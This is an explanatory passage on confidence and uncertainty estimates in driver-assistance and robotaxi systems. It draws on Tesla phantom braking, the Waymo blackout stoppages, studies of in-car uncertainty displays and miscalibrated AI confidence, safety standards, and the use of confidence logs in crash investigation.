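Tesla owners have reported the opposite error, sudden braking with no vehicle or obstacle ahead. After these complaints, NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years in February 2022. The "phantom braking" happened while the car's driver assistance was controlling its speed, often in sunshine on fast roads with shadows on them. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 incidents from Tesla, with some overlap.

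The typical complaint described a drop of 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the case on June 29, 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but added that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

Some patterns in Tesla's data matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which also led to the degradation detector. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may explain much of the decline, but complaint counts are an unreliable measure. NHTSA noted that complaints had also coincided with a recall, press coverage and the opening of the investigation.

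The absence of collisions makes sense given how little speed the cars lost. If the driver behind brakes in the same way after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by

lost gap = drop in speed × reaction time.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car slows by 15 mph, or 6.7 metres per second, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres. If it brakes to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 30 × 1.5 = 45 metres, and the second car just touches it. A false alarm that would be only a nuisance if the first car slowed briefly could therefore cause a collision if it stopped.

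### Standing still in a live lane

A stopped car remains a hazard because every approaching driver has to notice it in time. Suppose one driver in a thousand fails to, and 20 cars a minute come up behind it. The chance of a crash is about 2% after one minute and nearly 10% after five.

The deaths of two Tesla drivers in October 2025 show the danger of stopping on a freeway. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) relays reporting by the news site Electrek that matched both crashes to Tesla's filings with the regulator. On October 6, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida freeway at about 9:25 pm, and a truck clipped it and pushed it into another truck. On October 31, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am, and a pickup hit it from behind.

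The filings verify that driver assistance was engaged in both cars, but Tesla redacted the crash narratives, so the public does not know why the cars stopped. Low confidence is one of many possible reasons. The crashes are evidence only that stopping on a freeway can be deadly for a car's occupants.

The approaching vehicle may also be relying on software that fails to respond to a stopped car. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports an inquiry into crashes involving openpilot, another driver-assistance system. All five crashes were into stopped vehicles, and together they killed three people and injured 11. A robot car that stops in its lane whenever it is unsure depends on the human or software driving the vehicle behind it to avoid a collision.

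"Stop" is too vague an instruction for a fallback, because stopping on the hard shoulder, slowing down to leave at the next exit and braking to a halt in the middle lane carry very different risks. The planner should compare them as separate actions, each with its own expected loss, and the expected loss from standing still should grow with time.

### A power cut and 829 cars

Stopping is less likely to kill a car's passengers at city speeds, but many stopped cars can block the streets. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. California's Public Utilities Commission asked the company to explain why some had stopped in traffic lanes and junctions.

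In its reply, Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for an answer. This worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

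Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, which numbered fewer than 64. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved.

The 1,593 stops can include waits caused by ordinary traffic or the wider congestion, as well as stops at dark lights. Waymo had earlier reported, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Most crossings therefore involved no long wait, even if every stop was at a dark light. Both figures come from Waymo, which was arguing that the event called for no new rules. The commission had also asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo gave only the two-minute minimum in its reply.

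An invented example shows how a well-staffed help desk can fail so quickly. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 40 minutes, or 20 requests a minute in total. Twenty workers who need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 a minute, twice the usual demand. If the requests are independent, the number arriving each minute will typically vary by only four or five, and the workers will almost never fall behind.

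If a power cut makes each car request help once every ten minutes of driving, 80 requests arrive per minute at first, and the queue grows by 40 a minute. It levels off only because waiting cars send no new requests. Once 400 cars are stopped and waiting, the other half of the fleet sends 40 requests a minute, which the workers can just handle. Each stopped car then waits about ten minutes for an answer that takes a worker 30 seconds to give.

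It would be a mistake to plan as if requests from different cars were independent. Cars that run the same software tend to be uncertain about the same things, so when a whole district becomes unfamiliar, their requests come at the same time. A detector's errors are correlated in a similar way when it misses the same wheelchair user in every image.

Each car's request for help can be reasonable on its own. A second opinion at a dark junction is worth a few seconds of waiting. But the wait grows with the queue, and a car programmed to expect the usual wait will keep requesting help after the answer is no longer worth the delay. The method in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* avoids part of this problem by consulting a remote model only if the reply is expected in time. A taxi fleet could apply the same test to human help if its cars had access to the current waiting time and had something safe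 to do without an answer, such as pulling over before the junction.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and wrote that it was now adapting them to its current scale. By the end of January 2026, it had made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now alerts staff so they can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests.

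Marking the region is a good remedy because the cars' uncertainty had a common cause. Once someone has established that the power is out, hundreds of cars no longer need to request confirmation separately. But an error in that judgement would also affect hundreds of cars at once. For example, if the marked region included streets where the lights still worked, cars there might request confirmation less often when a camera failed to detect a red light.

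## What confidence estimates explain to passengers, engineers and regulators

When a car swerves or stops for no obvious reason, its passengers want to know why, and engineers and regulators want to know after a crash. McAllister and colleagues argued in 2017 that uncertainty estimates could help make driving software interpretable. They proposed heat maps of the model's uncertainty, an alarm for when the passenger has to take control, and answers to questions such as "Why did you suddenly shift left?" They hoped these would build passengers' trust, help engineers check a car against safety standards, and help insurers and courts decide who was liable.

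An uncertainty map shows where in an image a network is unsure, but not why. Glare and an unusual costume could produce the same bright patch on the map over a figure at the roadside. Using different colours for noise (aleatoric uncertainty) and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) would give part of the reason, but the scores for the two often fail to separate them.

The map also does not explain what the car did. McAllister and colleagues' example of a good answer to the question about shifting left is "I shifted left to give the cyclist on our right more space". If the network had detected that cyclist with 99% confidence, the map would be dark where the cyclist was, even though the cyclist caused the manoeuvre. To check the answer, an engineer would need to know which paths the planner compared, how it scored each one, and whether it would still have moved left without the cyclist.

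Two of their other proposals come closer to giving reasons. One is to use saliency methods, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The other is for engineers to alter part of an image and see whether the uncertainty changes. If the uncertainty about a figure disappears when they digitally remove the glare around it, glare was probably the cause. McAllister and colleagues described these ideas as in their infancy. They did not test any of their proposals on passengers, but other researchers have since tested similar displays.

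### Drivers who can see the car's uncertainty

In *Automation Transparency*, a 2019 driving-simulator study, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues showed some drivers a stylised heartbeat that sped up as the car's uncertainty rose. The 34 participants searched for targets on a tablet while the simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. The heartbeat ranged from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. After about 20 minutes, the car asked the participants to take over, seven seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle.

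Drivers with the heartbeat display had a minimum time to collision of 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.64 seconds for drivers without it, and they steered less sharply. They did not take over significantly faster (2.09 seconds against 2.36). They probably did better because of what they had noticed beforehand. In the 40 seconds of fog before the request to take over, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, while the other group's attention hardly changed.

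The display also had drawbacks. Drivers reported more effort, found fewer targets on the tablet even in clear air, and spent 12% of the time before the takeover looking at the heartbeat.

All the drivers could see the fog through the windscreen, but only those with the display reported less trust in the car as the fog thickened. They seem to have learned from the display that fog made the car less reliable. But a script set the display's heart rate according to visibility, so the experiment tested a perfect uncertainty estimate, which no perception network provides.

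*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies of how displaying a car's uncertainty affects drivers' trust. A simple human-like symbol raised trust in one study, while a row of bars lowered it in the other, by Helldin and others. But the drivers who saw the bars took control sooner. Lower trust can be a good result if the car is less reliable than drivers assume, so a trust rating alone cannot show whether a display works.

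A display also has to compete for attention with whatever else the driver is doing. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024), Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues had 215 people watch short documentaries during a simulated 14-minute automated drive. The videos played on a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's forward view. One group saw only the video. Another also saw coloured bars beside it that grew with the car's uncertainty. For a third group, a "check environment" message replaced the video whenever uncertainty was high. A fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions. The uncertainty values came from eighteen experts who had rated the drive in advance.

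| What drivers saw | Average time looking at the video display |
|---|---|
| Video only | 473 seconds |
| Video and bars | 512 seconds |
| Video with interruptions | 376 seconds |
| Video with bars and interruptions | 355 seconds |

With the bars alone, people spent slightly more time watching the video, but the increase could be due to chance. The interruptions reduced viewing time, even during the calmer stretches when the video played for everyone, so the missing picture was not the only reason. This suggests that changing what the driver can do works better than adding something else to look at. The published results cover only gaze and usability, so they do not show whether the interruptions led to safer takeovers.

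### Explanations that raise trust in a failing car

The hardest failures to explain are those in which the car gives no sign of doubt. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six such failures each in a simulator. The drivers saw no overlay, boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line showing its planned path, or both the boxes and the line. In the failures, the hazard had no box, the path ran into it, or both. The researchers left out confidence scores to avoid overloading the drivers.

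Drivers who saw the boxes reported better awareness of the situation than those with no overlay. Drivers who saw the planned path reported about 16 points more trust (scores ranged from 0 to 91), and those who saw both reported 21 points more. They gave these ratings after drives in which the car had failed. Showing clearly what the car will do next can therefore make people trust it more, even when that action is dangerous.

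None of the overlays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Darkness and hidden hazards mattered much more. Wang and colleagues' further analysis suggests that the overlays helped indirectly by improving awareness. However, the study had only 12 drivers per overlay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Pedestrians have even less time to interpret a display. In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 people in virtual reality crossed a road in front of a car that always stopped. On some crossings, a screen on the front of the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20% beside it. On others, the car braked unevenly to suggest hesitation. Participants preferred the screen. They trusted the car more and felt safer when the screen showed 90%. Four thought the percentage was the battery level, and some interpreted the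 uneven braking as a malfunction.

People learn little from a confidence percentage unless they know which event it refers to. One participant said, "if the car shows 90%, I'd feel safe to cross". If 90% is the probability that the car will stop, crossing would be reckless, because one car in ten would keep going. If it is the probability that the car has detected a pedestrian, a sensible planner would brake even at 20%.

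### Relying on a wrong percentage

The displays in these studies showed scripted values, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a real estimate is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a task unrelated to driving. Each of 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

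Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. They followed its wrong suggestions 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the calibrated AI, and its help improved their accuracy by 7 points instead of 12. People with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct suggestions, and their accuracy improved by 6.5 points.

A ten-point gap is not extreme for a perception network, since ordinary networks had larger average errors on corrupted photographs in the 2019 tests described earlier.

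In a second experiment with another 126 participants, Li and colleagues disclosed the miscalibration and gave feedback after each practice question. This time 74% of participants recognised the overconfidence and fewer followed bad advice, but participants also rejected more good advice, so their final results did not improve significantly. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found a similar trade-off from simply displaying confidence. People over-relied on the AI less often but under-relied on it more often, with no direct improvement in their performance.

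These experiments used simple tasks with no physical danger, and a driver may react differently. They still give good reason to doubt that a warning such as "confidence may be inaccurate" would make a poor estimate safe to display.

### More data, another sensor, or no explanation

Engineers have more time than drivers and can test what an estimate means. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) summarises how engineers use the split between the two kinds of uncertainty. They collect more labelled examples of the kinds of input where model ignorance is high, and look for additional input features or a more flexible model where data noise is high. On a vehicle, an additional feature often means another sensor, such as the radar in the fog example.

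Because the scores can mix the two causes, engineers should check which one is behind the errors before buying hardware. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in fog, and engineers retrain it with twice and then four times as many foggy images. If the miss rate falls to 14% and then 10%, collecting more images is worthwhile. If it stays near 19%, more such images probably won't help. The remaining misses could come from the camera or from too simple a network, and trying a larger network is usually cheaper than fitting a radar to every car.

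Zhu and colleagues' own proposal uses the split to decide which explanations to show:

1. If model ignorance is high, withhold the usual explanation and report that the model lacks training on such inputs.
2. If ignorance is low but data noise is high, show a *counterfactual*, the most similar training example with a different label.
3. If both are low, show how much each input feature contributed to the answer.

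For the third case they use SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. For example, if the average predicted probability is 30% and the prediction for one object is 90%, SHAP might attribute 40 points of the difference to the object's height and 20 to its speed. This explanation is fragile where the classes overlap, because a small change in the input can change the contributions a lot. A counterfactual is more useful there because an example with a different label is usually close by.

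Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits. When they used a noise score based on neighbouring training examples, higher noise went with closer counterfactuals on all ten tabular datasets, with rank correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. With the usual entropy split, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30. The rule would therefore have picked the wrong kind of explanation on some datasets, which makes the choice of uncertainty estimate as important as the rule itself.

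The case for withholding explanations rests partly on individual examples. For the digit image with the highest ignorance score, the counterfactual made no sense. Withholding it seems right, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether withholding such explanations improved people's decisions, or use driving images. A stable explanation can also be wrong about the world, for instance if the model has consistently learned to recognise pedestrians by the pavement behind them.

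### What safety standards require

A car can be dangerous even when no part of it is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses this kind of hazard. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" in the specification or in the performance of the electronics and software. The introduction separates the resulting hazards from those caused by failures, such as a camera that stops working.

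By this definition, a braking system not designed to recognise crossing trucks would have an insufficient specification. A camera system meant to work in low sun that loses the car ahead in glare would have insufficient performance. Overconfidence can also count as insufficient performance, since a network can run exactly as programmed and still report 99% confidence in a wrong answer.

The standard provides a general framework for arguing that a vehicle is safe and guidance on measures. Its stated scope does not include a calibration error that a perception network must meet. Since October 2025, ISO has listed the standard at stage 90.92, which means it is due for revision.

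ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 centres on the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. A confidence estimate can be part of that evidence but is not enough on its own.

Suppose a manufacturer claims in a safety case that its car will slow down whenever fog obscures its cameras' view. The manufacturer would have to show that the uncertainty score rises early enough in such fog, that the planner responds, and that slowing down is safe on that road. A low calibration error on a benchmark would not establish any of these points.

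### A confidence log after a crash

McAllister and colleagues also wanted investigators to be able to review a car's decisions after something goes wrong. A reliable, time-stamped log can show what the software reported and when, whether a value crossed an alert threshold, and whether the planner responded. The records from the Tempe crash, for example, showed that the software had detected the woman.

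Investigators cannot tell from a log whether a single probability was right or wrong. Suppose a car recorded a collision probability of 0.0005, drove on and crashed. If a fleet drove on in a million scenes with that same estimate, about 500 would end in a crash even if the estimate were perfectly calibrated. Investigators need records of the uneventful scenes too, because the estimate will look wrong every time if they examine only crashes. If the million scenes led to 5,000 crashes, the estimate was ten times too low. NHTSA requested this kind of evidence when it asked Tesla for counts of correct, false and missed alerts.

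Investigators also need to know how the software produced the number. Sansoni and Tosetti point out that g²o, a widely used program for robot mapping, accepts any measurement weights the engineer supplies, whether or not they reflect measured errors. A recorded "uncertainty" may therefore be a setting someone chose by hand. A softmax score may also mean something different after a software update changes the temperature.

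Engineers who have the original sensor data and the exact software version can rerun the scene, remove the glare or lower the braking threshold, and see what changes. This can provide evidence about the cause that the logged confidence value alone cannot. The Williston crash left no relevant camera images, so even a complete record of confidence scores could not have settled whether the trailer blended into the sky.

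High logged confidence also doesn't prove that the sensors were working properly. Sansoni and Tosetti describe attacks in which false satellite signals steadily pull an aircraft's estimated position off course. A navigation system that relies on those signals could record a small uncertainty around a position that is kilometres wrong. The log will also contain no score for a pedestrian the detector missed.
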